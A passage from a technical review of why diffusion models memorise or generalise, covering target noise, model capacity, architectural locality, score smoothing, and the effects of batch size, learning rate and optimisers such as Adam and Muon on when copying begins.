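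This supports the idea that a model can forget an example during training, but the mechanism differs from the one in the Gaussian-noise proof. The loss on varied images curves more steeply along the direction the targets moved the parameters, so its gradient pushes the parameters back more strongly, with or without noise.

### Is noise in the target the cause?

Two papers from 2025 disagree about a narrower kind of randomness, that of the training target. The target at a noisy point y depends on which example produced y, and equals the empirical score only on average. Vastola (2025) argues in *Generalization through variance* that this randomness strongly affects whether diffusion models generalise.

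In Vastola's theory, a model trained on a finite number of noisy targets learns the empirical score plus an error. Averaged over training runs, sampling from the model is like following the empirical score with extra random pushes. If the error averages to zero, those pushes are the only reason samples differ from training examples. They are strongest where the target varies most, mainly in the gaps between examples, so the model tends to fill those gaps. The target hardly varies around an isolated example, which would explain why models tend to memorise outliers.

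The effect is easy to see in small models. Vastola trained 100 linear models on the points −1, 0 and 1, and on average they generated values between the points. When the training data were the four corners of a square, the choice of features and the square's orientation determined which gaps the models filled. The effect disappears if the number of features stays fixed while the number of noisy training draws grows without limit. Vastola mostly leaves out learning dynamics and does not analyse U-Nets.

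The earlier example with training points at −1 and +1 shows a problem with this account. At σ = 0.1 and y = 0, the target is +100 or −100 with equal probability, so its variance is 10,000. At y = 0.03 the variance is 99, and at y = 0.5 it is practically zero. But a noised training example lands within 0.03 of the midpoint less than once in 10²¹ draws, so these noisy targets almost never occur in training. The d/σ² formula applies to data with a density, where many clean examples could have produced each noisy one. At σ = 0.5, 2.3 per cent of noised examples cross the midpoint. Target noise can matter only at noise levels high enough for such crossings to occur in practice.

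Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, found that for images the random target differs much in direction from the exact one only during a short early part of the sampling path. Flow matching mixes noise and data in the proportions 1 − t and t, with t running from 0 to 1. They compared the two targets for 256 pairs of noise vectors and CIFAR-10 images. The targets became almost parallel before t reached 0.2, when the noise still has four times the weight of the image. This happened much later for two-dimensional toy data and earlier for images of higher resolution, so intuition from low-dimensional examples is misleading here.

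The early part of the path could still determine whether a sample is new. Bertrand and colleagues generated images by following the exact empirical velocity up to some time t and the trained network after that. Switching at t = 0.2 or earlier gave images as new as those from the network alone, but switching at t = 0.4 or later gave nearly the same images as the exact velocity, which reproduces training data. Novelty therefore arises early, partly while the target is still random, so this test could not rule out target noise as a cause.

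The main experiment replaced the random target with a weighted average over 128, 256 or 1,000 training images, always including the one that produced the noisy input. This keeps the target correct on average and reduces its variance. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, FID against both training and test images improved slightly as the targets became more exact.

This is strong evidence that good image quality doesn't depend on target noise. It is weaker evidence about copying, because FID doesn't detect copies and the results include no measurement of τ_mem. A direct test would train one model with each kind of target on small datasets and compare when copies appear.

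The result does not rule out effects from other kinds of noise. *Gradient Variance Reveals Failure Modes in Flow-Based Generative Models* (2025) examined flow models trained on CelebA with deliberately shuffled pairs of starting points and images. Without noise along the path between them, the models tended to memorise the wrong pairs, while a little added noise made them more likely to learn the correct mapping. Memorising pairs is different from copying images, but the finding shows that noise in the inputs can affect what a model memorises even if noise in the targets does not.

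Bertrand and colleagues' experiment with averaged targets also kept the random batches, noise levels and noise vectors, so it does not contradict the stability bounds. Two other results are better evidence that gradient noise is not the main cause of the delay in copying. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay still grows with n when every step uses the whole training set, and the kernel calculations based on gradient flow predict the delay without any gradient noise.

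## Explanations from model size, architecture and the loss

Some explanations, unlike those so far, do not depend on how training proceeds. A network may be too small to represent the empirical score, or its architecture may prevent it from doing so. The training loss may also be one for which an imperfect fit gives good new samples.

### Too few parameters to copy

Model size was the first explanation to gain wide support. Marion and Wu summarise work from 2023 and 2024 by groups led by Gu, Yoon (*Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*) and Kadkhodaie as showing that a diffusion model copies when its training set is small enough and generalises otherwise. The training-set size at which copying disappears depends on the model. Bonnaire and colleagues, citing Kadkhodaie's group, say that above this size training ends at a smooth score that does not depend on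 which examples the model saw.

George, Veiga and Macris (2025) calculated such a threshold for the random-feature network described earlier, in which only the second layer learns. According to Bonnaire and colleagues, a network trained for unlimited time can fit individual examples if n is below p, the number of features. If n is above p, the network still overfits, but much less, and it cannot memorise its training data.

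In this model, p is the number of features, not parameters. Each feature has d trainable weights, one for each number in the output, so the network has dp parameters, while the training set contains dn numbers. At the threshold n = p, the network therefore has one parameter for every number in the training data. U-Nets may not follow the same rule, but it gives a rough sense of scale. By this count, the 500-million-parameter network of Favero and colleagues could store about 160,000 CIFAR-10 images, more than three times the 50,000 in the training set. A model with 1 billion parameters and 2 billion training images would have half a parameter per image. It could still store a small part of its data, but it could not copy most of it however long it trained. The capacity explanation is therefore strongest for the largest training sets.

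Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, offer a reason why capacity should matter even when a model can represent the true distribution exactly. Their data come from K Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. Their models are the ideal denoisers for mixtures of M clusters, and training adjusts the cluster centres and their common width. When M = K, the model can match the true distribution. When M equals n, the number of training examples, it can copy them all by placing a cluster of zero width on each. When M is between K and n, it can either match the true distribution or store M of the examples.

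Their hypothesis is that training ends in copying whenever the partial copier has the lower training loss. Suppose the true clusters have variance 1 in every direction, and let r = μ²/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio. In high dimensions, the squared denoising errors, beyond the error of the exact minimiser, are approximately

true denoiser: d/(1 + r)

partial copier: C(1 − M/n)d, with C between 1 and 2

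The true denoiser makes a small error on every training example. The partial copier makes almost none on the examples it has stored and a large one on the rest. The two losses are equal at

M/n = 1 − 1/(C(1 + r))

For r = 9, copying gives the lower loss once the model can store between 90 and 95 per cent of the training set. At higher noise (smaller r) the threshold is lower, so the overall threshold depends on how much weight training gives to each noise level.

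Buchanan and colleagues then trained these models by gradient descent and recorded the smallest M at which the distance-ratio test classed at least half of the samples as copies. This threshold was about 0.8n for every combination of n, d and K. The theory predicts that the threshold is proportional to n, but it does not predict the factor 0.8, because the researchers fitted the noise-level weights to the observed transitions. However, the fitted weights also worked in settings left out of the fit. The theory compares only two possible end points of training and does not predict how long training takes to reach either.

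Small size protects a model against memorisation but can reduce image quality. The narrowest of the CIFAR-10 U-Nets that Farghly and colleagues trained made poor images. Among the wider ones, held-out error rose with width when the researchers took the checkpoint with the lowest training loss from each run, but not when they used early stopping. In this experiment, a developer could therefore avoid the rise and still use a large network.

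### Architectures that rule out exact copying

A network with many parameters can still be unable to represent the empirical score if its architecture restricts what each output may depend on. *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) builds a closed-form model from two such restrictions. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is translation symmetry, which means that the network applies the same rule at every position, as convolution does. According to Marion and Wu's summary, Kamb and Ganguli suggest that such restrictions determine a model's ability to generate new samples.

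An example with two-pixel images shows how locality prevents copying. Suppose the training set consists of (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), and the network must denoise each pixel without using the other. It minimises its loss by applying the one-dimensional empirical denoiser from the earlier example to each pixel separately. Each pixel then ends at −1 or +1, independently of the other, so half of the samples are (−1, +1) or (+1, −1), which are not in the training set. Further training would not change this result, because the loss is already as low as the architecture allows.

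In a larger image, each pixel follows the training images whose patches best match its surroundings. Different parts of a sample can therefore come from different training images and, with translation symmetry, from different positions in them. These combinations are new but not always correct. In the two-pixel case, for example, half of the samples are errors if the two pixels are always equal in the true images.

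Strict locality does not hold in ordinary U-Nets. Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets that reduce a 32 × 32 image to a 4 × 4 grid partway through and use self-attention, which links distant parts of the image. Each output pixel can therefore depend on the whole input. U-Nets also copied training images in the runs on CelebA and CIFAR-10, so their architecture does not prevent copying, though it may make copying harder to learn.

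Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of this weaker kind, arguing that convolutional denoisers naturally learn geometry-adaptive harmonic representations, wave-like patterns that adapt to the shapes in an image. A network with this preference should learn a smooth score more easily than the steep fields around individual examples. But what a network learns easily depends on how it is trained, so the explanation must also include the optimiser.

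### Why an inexact score can give good samples

A model that fails to learn the empirical score can still generate poor samples, since a badly wrong score would produce noise. One argument from the form of the loss is that diffusion models learn the gradient of a log-density, and that smoothing this gradient moderately does little harm.

For two training points in the plane, at (−1, 0) and (+1, 0), the horizontal part of the empirical score is the steep function from the one-dimensional example, and the vertical part is −y₂/σ², which is linear in the height y₂. Averaging the score over a small symmetric window around each position makes the horizontal rise gentler but leaves the vertical part unchanged, because the differences above and below cancel. The sampler still pulls every sample onto the horizontal axis at full strength, but it no longer forces all of them to the two training points.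 Smoothing the density instead of the score would spread the samples in every direction, including off the axis.

Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*. If all the training examples lie in a flat subspace, averaging the score over a centred window of any shape has exactly the same effect as averaging only within the subspace, provided the window is the same everywhere. On a curved surface (a manifold), the two agree approximately. The approximation is good when the distance the window extends off the surface is small relative to a length that shrinks as the surface becomes more curved.

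In their experiments with training points on a circle, moderate smoothing filled the gaps between the points. As they increased the smoothing, the fit to the true circle improved and then worsened. They also smoothed the score for 100 handwritten 4s, each encoded as 32 numbers, which produced new, recognisable 4s. When they instead smoothed the density enough to produce equally new images, the images quickly degraded.

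The size of the window also determines the shape the samples follow. For points on a wavy ring, small windows preserved the waves, larger ones gave a plain circle, and still larger ones pulled all the samples to the centre. Farghly and colleagues chose the window themselves in all these experiments. The form of the loss explains how smoothing affects samples, but something else must cause a trained network to smooth by the right amount.

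Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, connects the smoothing with neural networks, using training points at −1 and +1. Chen's smoothed score matches the low-noise empirical score near each point and follows a straight line between them, starting at a distance κσ from each point. For σ = 0.1 and κ = 2, the slope of this line is 25, compared with 9,900 for the empirical score at the midpoint. With the smoothed score, a sampler that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.5 instead of at +1. Small ReLU networks trained with weight decay learned functions very close to the smoothed score. Chen also proves that, at low noise, the smoothed score bends only slightly more than the straightest function with an equally small loss.

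The same formulas show a limit to the effect. Any sample that starts outside the straight section ends exactly on a training point. If the samples at a low noise level are distributed like the noised training set, the share that ends between the two points depends only on κ:

| κ | Excess loss, multiplied by σ² | Share of samples ending between the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.075 | 16% |
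| 2 | 0.006 | 2% |

A score of zero everywhere would have a loss of about 1 on this scale. Chen's proof covers values of κ above about 1.9, where fewer than 3 per cent of the samples are new. If a network fits the low noise levels this closely, smoothing at those levels cannot explain most of its new samples. Their novelty must arise at higher noise, before a sample is attached to one training point. This agrees with the experiment by Bertrand and colleagues, in which the early part of the sampling path determined whether an image was new.

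Chen also trained two-layer networks without weight decay on points spaced evenly around a circle. The learned scores were still smoother than the empirical score, especially along the circle, and the samples filled the gaps between neighbouring points along nearly straight lines. Because the loss had no penalty, the smoothing must have come from the network, from gradient descent or from both. By contrast, Chen notes, stopping the sampler early while using the exact empirical score only adds noise to the training examples.

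### Learning the surface before the density

Li and colleagues (2025) and Shen and colleagues (2026) prove that score matching learns the surface containing the data more easily than it learns the density of the data along that surface. Marion and Wu cite these results as a statistical argument for why models learn the surface before they start to memorise.

The size of the score gives one reason to expect such an order. At a distance σ from the surface, the pull back towards it has a strength of about 1/σ, while a smooth density changes the score along the surface only by an amount of order 1. At σ = 0.01, ignoring the pull would add about 10,000 times as much to a squared loss as ignoring the effect of the density.

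At that distance, the pull towards the surface and the empirical score's pull towards an individual training point both have a strength of about 1/σ, so strength does not explain why copying comes late. The pull towards the surface changes slowly from place to place, whereas the pull towards training points reverses between every two neighbours. If gradient descent favours smooth functions, it will learn the pull towards the surface first. This preference is the spectral bias behind the training-time view.

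### One network for every noise level

Developers usually train a single network for all noise levels, mainly to save computation. In their paper on benign overfitting, Farghly and colleagues show that sharing a network also limits overfitting. They analyse an extreme linear case in which the score must be the same at every noise level. In a direction where the true data vary but the training examples do not, a separate linear model for one noise level learns a slope of −1/σ², while the shared model learns −1 divided by the average of σ² over all the training levels.

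For data of variance 1, as in the earlier table for this kind of model, the correct slope is −1. The separate model for σ = 0.1 ends with a slope of −100, a squared error of 9,801 per dimension. If the average of σ² is 0.25, the shared model ends with a slope of −4, a squared error of 9. These values assume unlimited training, so the shared model's protection does not depend on stopping early.

Farghly and colleagues tested the idea on a U-Net that did not receive the noise level as an input. They trained it on increasingly wide ranges of noise levels and measured its training and test errors at the lowest noise level. As the range widened, the training error rose, while the test error fell and then rose. Practical networks receive the noise level and can adjust to it, so the effect is presumably weaker in them.

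### Training-set size against model size

Bonnaire and colleagues combine capacity and training time in one diagram, with axes for training-set size n and parameter count p. If n exceeds a threshold n*(p), the network cannot represent the empirical score and never copies its training data, however long it trains. Below the threshold, it eventually copies, but a developer can prevent this by stopping training between τ_gen, when samples become good, and τ_mem, when copying begins. For very small n, this interval disappears because the network is already copying by the time its samples are good.

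Bonnaire and colleagues measured part of this diagram with U-Nets of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters on CelebA. For each network, they looked for the smallest training set that gave no copies after training for τ_gen, 3τ_gen and 8τ_gen. For the 4-million-parameter network, the earlier formulas give sizes of about 330, 1,000 and 2,700 images, so the boundary moves upwards as training continues. They expect it to approach n*(p) as training time grows without bound, but they did not measure that limit for U-Nets.

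This moving boundary suggests another reading of the findings from 2023 and 2024. Suppose a researcher trains networks of different widths W for 1 million steps each. Since τ_mem on CelebA was proportional to n/W, copying should disappear above the following sizes:

| Width W | Parameters | Training images needed to avoid copying |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | about 1,700 |
| 32 | 4 million | about 3,300 |
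| 64 | 16 million | about 6,700 |

Limited training time sets the threshold, which under the same scaling would double if the researcher trained for 2 million steps. The threshold also rises with model size, as a capacity limit would, so a researcher who keeps the training budget fixed cannot distinguish a time limit from a capacity limit.

With longer training, even small networks can memorise their data. Baptista and colleagues trained U-Nets with roughly 10,000 to 10 million parameters on two black-and-white images, each with a white square in one corner. Every network eventually produced only the two training images, and the larger networks did so sooner. Two images are very easy to store, so the result is little help in locating n*(p). It does show that a network much smaller than the others may still be large relative to its data.

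In the random-feature model, the capacity threshold is known and the two kinds of protection overlap. The factor (1 − √(p/n))², which scales the smallest eigenvalue of the modes that fit individual examples, falls to almost zero at n = p and rises again to 0.25 by n = 4p. So the slowest of these modes takes longest to learn when n is close to p. Beyond that point, more data no longer delays these modes, but it reduces the overfitting they cause.

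Marion and Wu point out that a single ratio of model size to data cannot summarise all this. In their runs, sample quality improved both with more data, which lowers the ratio, and with larger networks, which raise it.

### Penalties, small networks and early stopping

Developers can also regularise a model explicitly. Baptista and colleagues compared several methods on 20 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. They counted a sample as a copy if it lay within a small fixed distance of a training point.

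Their simplest penalty adds c/σ² times the squared length of the score to the loss, a form of Tikhonov regularisation. The exact minimiser becomes

σ²/(σ² + c) × empirical score

When σ is well above √c, this changes little. At lower noise, it keeps the score from growing without limit, so the sampler stops at a distance of order √c from a training point. With c = 0.0001, that distance is about 0.01, and the samples still collapsed onto the training points. With c = 0.01, it is about 0.1, and most samples stayed away from them.

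This lowers the count of copies without adding any information about what lies between the examples. Each sample still resembles one training point plus some noise, much as if the sampler had stopped early. The second method, empirical Bayes regularisation, weakens the score wherever the density of the noised training set falls below a constant. It reduced copying in a similar way. It provably recovers the true score as n grows if the constant is scaled correctly, but the sampler has to use the whole training set at every step.

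For comparison, Baptista and colleagues trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on the same points. A network with 256 units per layer produced more copies as training went from 5,000 to 300,000 passes. When training was fixed at 200,000 passes, wider networks copied more, across sizes from 508 to 69,388 parameters. Stopping early or using a small network therefore had effects similar to those of the penalties. Baptista and colleagues add that it can be hard to know in advance when to stop or how small to make the network, and that no theory guides either choice.

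The comparison measures only how close samples are to training points, so it does not show which method produces samples that best match the true distribution. Adding noise to the training data would also score well on this measure.

The form of the loss also affected copying. At every width and training time that Baptista and colleagues tried, networks trained to predict the noise, whose output the sampler then divides by σ, copied more than networks trained to output the score directly. Dividing by σ makes the score grow at low noise, whereas networks that output the score have to learn this growth. Most practical models predict the noise, so they lack this protection against copying.

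### How architecture sets the learning times

The architectural and training-time explanations can both apply to the same network. The NTK depends on the architecture, and its eigenvalues set the learning times in the lazy regime. Changing the architecture can therefore change both τ_gen and τ_mem.

The random-feature model of Bonnaire and colleagues allows a calculation of how much. Suppose that p is much larger than n and n much larger than d, that the data have variance 1, and that the noise is low. Their formulas then give

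τ_mem/τ_gen ≈ (a²/b²) · n/d

Here a² measures the linear part of the network's nonlinear function φ, and b² measures the rest. For a standard normal z, a is the average of zφ(z), and b² is the average of φ(z)² minus a². For φ = tanh, which is nearly linear around zero, a²/b² is about 13. For a step function that outputs −1 or +1, it is about 1.8. Replacing tanh with the step function, with the same data and optimiser, reduces the ratio of the two timescales by a factor of more than seven. If φ is exactly linear, b is zero and the model is a linear denoiser, which never fits individual examples.

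Such a formula cannot give the learning times of practical networks, because these networks differ in more than one function and their kernels change during training. Wang and Pehlevan found a difference between fully connected and convolutional U-Nets, which suggests that architecture matters for practical networks too, but their finding concerns early learning, not the onset of copying. Marion and Wu studied only U-Nets because they found it difficult to compare architectures in a controlled way.

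## How batch size, learning rate and optimiser change the onset of copying

The three optimisation accounts predict different effects from changing the training settings. If spectral bias causes the delay and the steps are small, τ_mem should depend on n and on the learning rate times the number of steps. Batch size should hardly matter, because a small batch gives the same gradient on average as a large one. The bound on the influence of a single example contains bτ^a/n, where b is the batch size, so larger batches weaken that guarantee. The stability theorem limits only where training can settle, so it doesn't predict an onset time.

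### Sweeps on CIFAR-10

In the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier, Marion and Wu also varied the batch size from 16 to 128 and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004, always using Adam. They took τ_mem to be the point where the test loss separates from the training loss. They also counted copies, defining a copy as a sample whose features in a copy-detection network have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of a training image. They measured quality mainly by the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the features of generated and real images along many directions, and recorded its lowest value before τ_mem.

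To compare runs, they plotted every measurement against a normalised time:

T = τ × (2,048/n) × (b/16) × (η/0.00001)

The constants are the smallest values in each sweep. T is proportional to the learning rate times the number of passes through the training set.

| Setting increased | Onset in normalised time | Copying rate after onset | Best quality before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set size n | unchanged | slower | better |
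| Batch size b | unchanged | unchanged | worse |
| Learning rate η | later | little effect | better |

In normalised time, the onset of memorisation did not change with batch size, so a model trained with batches of 128 began to memorise after about an eighth as many steps as one trained with batches of 16. Marion and Wu had instead expected the noisier gradients of small batches to slow copying. The bound on the influence of one example is at least compatible with the unchanged onset, because it depends on roughly the number of passes when a is close to 1.

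The onset at high learning rates is also later only in relative terms. For example, if raising the rate 40-fold makes the model start copying after a tenth as many steps, the normalised onset is four times later. Marion and Wu link the effect to the edge of stability, because beyond a certain rate larger steps no longer speed up training in proportion. Their highest rate was close to the point where training diverges.

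*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) offers another reason, that larger steps add noise, which discourages memorisation. But smaller batches also add noise, and they did not change the normalised onset. Noise more plausibly explains the gain in quality, which both small batches and large learning rates produced. The gain from small batches may have a simpler cause, though, which is more training steps. A run with batches of 16 takes eight times as many steps before its onset as one with batches of 128.

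### Steps or passes through the data

Favero and colleagues, by contrast, found that batch size had little effect on when memorisation began. They trained their one-hidden-layer network on 128 points, using batches from 8 points up to the full set. The training and test losses separated at about the same step for every batch size, both in the lazy regime and when the network could learn features. They conclude that the number of steps controls memorisation, and they call it a misconception that memorisation depends on how often the network revisits each example.

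The full-batch runs of Bonnaire and colleagues also conflict with Marion and Wu's formula, which predicts that copying begins at the same step for every training set when b = n. In full-batch runs on 128 to 512 CelebA images, copying began at a step proportional to n, so it started about four times as late with 512 images as with 128. The onset was also proportional to n in full-batch training on the eight-dimensional Gaussian mixture, for up to 4,096 points.

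| Experiment | Optimiser | Batch sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marion and Wu, U-Net on CIFAR-10 | Adam | 16 to 128 | onset proportional to n/b |
| Favero and colleagues, one hidden layer, n = 128 | SGD | 8 to 128 (all) | onset independent of b |
| Bonnaire and colleagues, U-Net on CelebA | SGD with momentum | all of n | onset proportional to n |
| Bonnaire and colleagues, Gaussian mixture | SGD with momentum; Adam | all of n | onset proportional to n |

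The definition of onset probably isn't the cause. Marion and Wu define it by the separation of the losses, as do Favero and colleagues, and on CelebA that separation followed the same law in n as the appearance of copies.

The optimiser could explain part of the conflict. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. If random variation dominates those gradients, their root mean square falls with batch size b as 1/√b, and the step along the true gradient grows as √b. An eightfold larger batch would then bring the onset forward by a factor of about 2.8. If there is little random variation, batch size makes no difference. Neither case gives the factor of eight that Marion and Wu found. They judged that factor from the overlap of plotted curves and estimated the training loss from a single batch, so the true dependence on batch size may be somewhat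 weaker.

Learning-rate scaling seems unlikely to account for the rest, because Marion and Wu treat batch size and learning rate as separate sweeps. If the learning rate had increased in proportion to batch size, as is common practice, the kernel theory would predict an onset proportional to n/b, which would account for the rest.

The studies also tested different ranges of batch size relative to the training set. Marion and Wu's batches contain between 0.8 and 6.25 per cent of the data for a training set of 2,048 images, the size in their representative run. The batches of Favero and colleagues contain between 6.25 and 100 per cent. Batch size might affect the onset of copying when batches are a tiny sample of the data and stop affecting it as they approach the full set, which would reconcile the results. However, no experiment here covers both ranges with the same network.

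Such an experiment would train one U-Net on the same images with batches from 16 up to the full set, once with SGD and once with Adam, at a constant learning rate. It would record both the loss gap and the share of copies. Suppose that memorisation begins at 80,000 steps for n = 2,048 and b = 16. The candidate explanations then predict these onsets:

| Change | Steps set the onset | Passes set the onset | Adam with very noisy gradients |
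|---|---|---|---|
| b = 128, same n | 80,000 | 10,000 | about 28,000 |
| b = 32 and n = 4,096 | 160,000 | 80,000 | about 113,000 |

A further run could fill each batch of 128 with 16 images, each noised eight times. Each image would then appear in as many updates as with ordinary batches of 16, but the gradients would be less noisy. If copying still came early, the cause would be the reduced gradient noise or the extra noised copies, not the number of updates that included each image.

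If the onset of copying depends on the number of passes over the data, stopping at a τ_mem measured in steps with small batches could be far too late when training with large ones. Until this is settled, the safe choice is to stop at the earlier of the step-based and pass-based predictions.

### Adam, Muon and the slow directions

Adam changes the learning times even when batch size has no effect. On the Gaussian mixture, Bonnaire and colleagues found that Adam reached both τ_gen and τ_mem in far fewer steps than SGD, while τ_mem stayed proportional to n. Favero and colleagues compared the two optimisers on strings from an artificial grammar, giving each the largest learning rate at which training reliably converged, and found nearly identical curves for the share of copies. In their one-hidden-layer network, Adam shifted the training-loss curves by a constant factor and kept the scaling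 with n. Shortening both times by the same factor leaves the ratio τ_mem/τ_gen unchanged, so these results suggest that Adam mostly does not weaken the protection against memorisation.

Wang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found larger differences, especially for Muon, a newer optimiser. Before each step, Muon makes the singular values of each weight matrix's averaged gradient roughly equal, so the weights move about as fast in directions where the gradient is weak as in those where it is strong.

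They trained a U-Net with 6.5 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10, five times with each optimiser, for 200,000 steps on 2,000 images and 400,000 steps on 10,000. They placed τ_gen where the FID reached a preset target, and τ_mem where 5 per cent of samples were copies by the distance-ratio test. (AdamW in the table is a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately.)

| n | Optimiser | τ_gen in steps | τ_mem in steps | τ_mem/τ_gen |
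|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | SGD | 16,000 | not reached | over 12 |
| 2,000 | AdamW | 14,000 | 124,000 | 8.9 |
| 2,000 | Muon | 8,000 | 28,000 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | SGD | 18,000 | not reached | over 22 |
| 10,000 | AdamW | 14,000 | not reached | over 28 |
| 10,000 | Muon | 12,000 | 96,000 | 8.0 |

A general speed-up cannot explain the Muon results, because the ratio falls too. Muon's onset also grew more slowly than the number of images, n. Five times as many images delayed it by a factor of 3.4, which implies an exponent of about 0.77, though from only two points. The quality targets were lenient (FID 88 for the smaller set and 64.9 for the larger), and stricter targets would narrow all these windows.

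According to the spectral account, gradient flow is slow to fit individual examples because the modes that fit them have small eigenvalues. Wang, Wang and Cai analyse an idealised version of Muon in which each mode moves towards its target at constant speed, so the learning time is the distance to the target divided by the speed and doesn't depend on the eigenvalue. In one solvable example, this optimiser fitted half of the sample-specific part at time 4 for every n from 64 to 512. When they switched to gradient flow at time 2, the onset ranged from time 28 at n = 64 to time 210 at n = 512.

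In their random-feature experiments, the onset grew as n to the power 1.00 for gradient flow, 0.65 for Adam and 0.20 for Muon at the lower of two noise levels. The exponents depend on the setting, since Muon's rose to 0.60 when the data had 16 dimensions instead of 64. Adam's exponent conflicts with the linear law in the other studies. With an exponent of 0.65, a 16-fold larger training set would delay copying about sixfold instead of 16-fold, a difference that would be visible in a rescaled plot. For U-Nets trained with Adam, the CIFAR-10 runs of both Favero and colleagues and Marion and Wu support an exponent near 1, so I would not apply the random-feature value to practical networks.

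Wang, Wang and Cai also trained with Muon until the FID reached its target, then switched at once to SGD with momentum. On 2,000 images, this lengthened the observed window between good samples and copies from 20,000 steps to 186,000. A gradual switch gave a window of 166,000 steps but better images, with an FID of 77.8 at step 60,000 compared with 81.5. So the updates made after samples become good largely determine when copying begins, and starting with a fast optimiser does little to hasten it.

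Step size is part of the reason. In another variant of the gradual switch, the researchers rescaled every update to a standard size, and the window shrank to 30,000 steps. Without rescaling, updates become small once only weak gradients remain, so the model learns the sample-specific modes slowly.

Developers still have reason to adopt Muon. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports lower validation loss per step than with AdamW for models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, and image-quality scores 13 to 19 per cent better. We don't yet know whether large models trained with Muon also copy sooner. In a related warning from language models, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with Muon began to memorise corrupted examples much earlier than those fine-tuned with two other optimisers.

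### Learning-rate schedules and weight averaging

A falling learning rate could either delay copying or make it easier. In the kernel theory, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over training. A linear decay to zero halves that sum compared with a constant rate, which should delay the slow modes. But the stability limit rises as the rate falls, so sharper solutions become reachable late in training. None of the sweeps above varied the schedule, so they do not show which effect is larger.

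Learning-rate schedules can also change sample quality without a matching change in the loss. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that two schedules without a conventional gradual decay sometimes gave worse samples despite reasonably good losses. The paper conjectures that the whole course of training affects the final model.

Many developers generate samples from a running average of the weights, called an exponential moving average (EMA). Marion and Wu used a decay factor of 0.9999, which averages over roughly the last 10,000 steps, while Bonnaire and colleagues used no averaging. The average lags behind the current weights, so a model that uses it may begin to copy later. A lag of up to 10,000 steps matters little if copying begins after 300,000 steps, but a lot if it begins after 28,000.

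Weight averaging and learning-rate decay both reduce the effect of gradient noise. For one parameter with a quadratic loss, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that if the learning rate falls roughly as 1/τ, the variance from that noise also falls as 1/τ. The average distance to the minimum then falls only as 1/τ, whereas it falls exponentially at a constant learning rate. If the minimum is the empirical score, this slower approach could help delay copying.

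### A theory of the path

The stability theorem limits only where training ends, so it cannot explain the benefits of a large learning rate that Marion and Wu saw before copying began. The fixed-kernel theory does not explain them either, because its loss is quadratic in the parameters and the sharpness therefore never changes. In that theory, a larger rate speeds up the slow modes without changing the normalised onset, until the rate exceeds the stability limit and training diverges.

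Marion and Wu suggest applying central flows to score matching. A central flow is an equation for the averaged path of an optimiser that oscillates at the edge of stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derive it by averaging the gradient over the oscillations. For gradient descent with one unstable direction, the result is

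dθ/dτ = −η (∇L + ½ v ∇S)

where L is the loss, S is the sharpness, v is the variance of the oscillations and τ counts steps. While S is below 2/η, v is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. When S reaches 2/η and would otherwise keep rising, v takes the one value that holds it there:

v = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

For example, suppose there are two parameters, with −∇L = (1, 1) and ∇S = (0, 2). Then v = 1, the extra term cancels the second component of −∇L, and the parameters move in the direction (1, 0). Training keeps lowering the loss, but only in directions that leave the sharpness unchanged.

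In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the sharpness reached 2/η after about 2,900 steps. From then on, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow and moved steadily away from gradient flow. The theory therefore covers the long stretch of training that the stability theorem leaves out.

In diffusion models, this limit on sharpness could explain both of Marion and Wu's learning-rate results. If fitting individual examples raises the sharpness more than learning the population score does, a network at the limit would keep learning the population score but make little progress on fitting individual examples. Copying would then begin later, leaving more time for samples to improve. This premise needs testing, because Wu and colleagues' link between a sharply bending score and a sharp loss is tight only when the training loss is close to its minimum, and the loss is not yet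 that low during the useful window.

The derivation of central flows is informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives it a firmer basis for losses of the form g + εh, where g is a steep valley, h is a gentle slope along its floor and ε is small. The parameters oscillate from one step to the next, the sharpness corrects itself over about 1/√ε steps, and progress along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these times are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, the averaged path approaches the central flow. The argument is still not a proof, because it assumes that the limiting path stays within the sharpness limit, and Berthier notes that artificial examples can violate this assumption.

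Central flows also don't yet cover the training runs they would need to explain. Cohen, Damian and colleagues treat only full-batch training and leave open an extension to random batches. They have a version for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, but Marion and Wu trained with Adam itself, using batches of at most 128 images. In their runs, batch size affected both the number of steps before copying and the quality of the samples.

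## Whether a model that does not copy has learned the distribution

A model that generates only static never copies its training data, so a lack of copies is poor evidence of what a model has learned. Marion and Wu therefore distinguish novelty (samples are not copies) from fidelity (samples match the true distribution). The linear law for τ_mem concerns only novelty. The delay in copying is most useful if, before τ_mem, the model gets close to the population score and its samples do not yet depend on which examples it was trained on.

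### Two models with no training images in common

Researchers can test that dependence by training two models on separate samples of the same data and comparing what they generate. Kadkhodaie's group compared models at the end of training. Favero and colleagues extended the test to checkpoints throughout training, using two U-Nets trained on disjoint sets of 2,048 CelebA faces. At each checkpoint, both models generated images from the same starting noise, with the same random draws at every sampling step.

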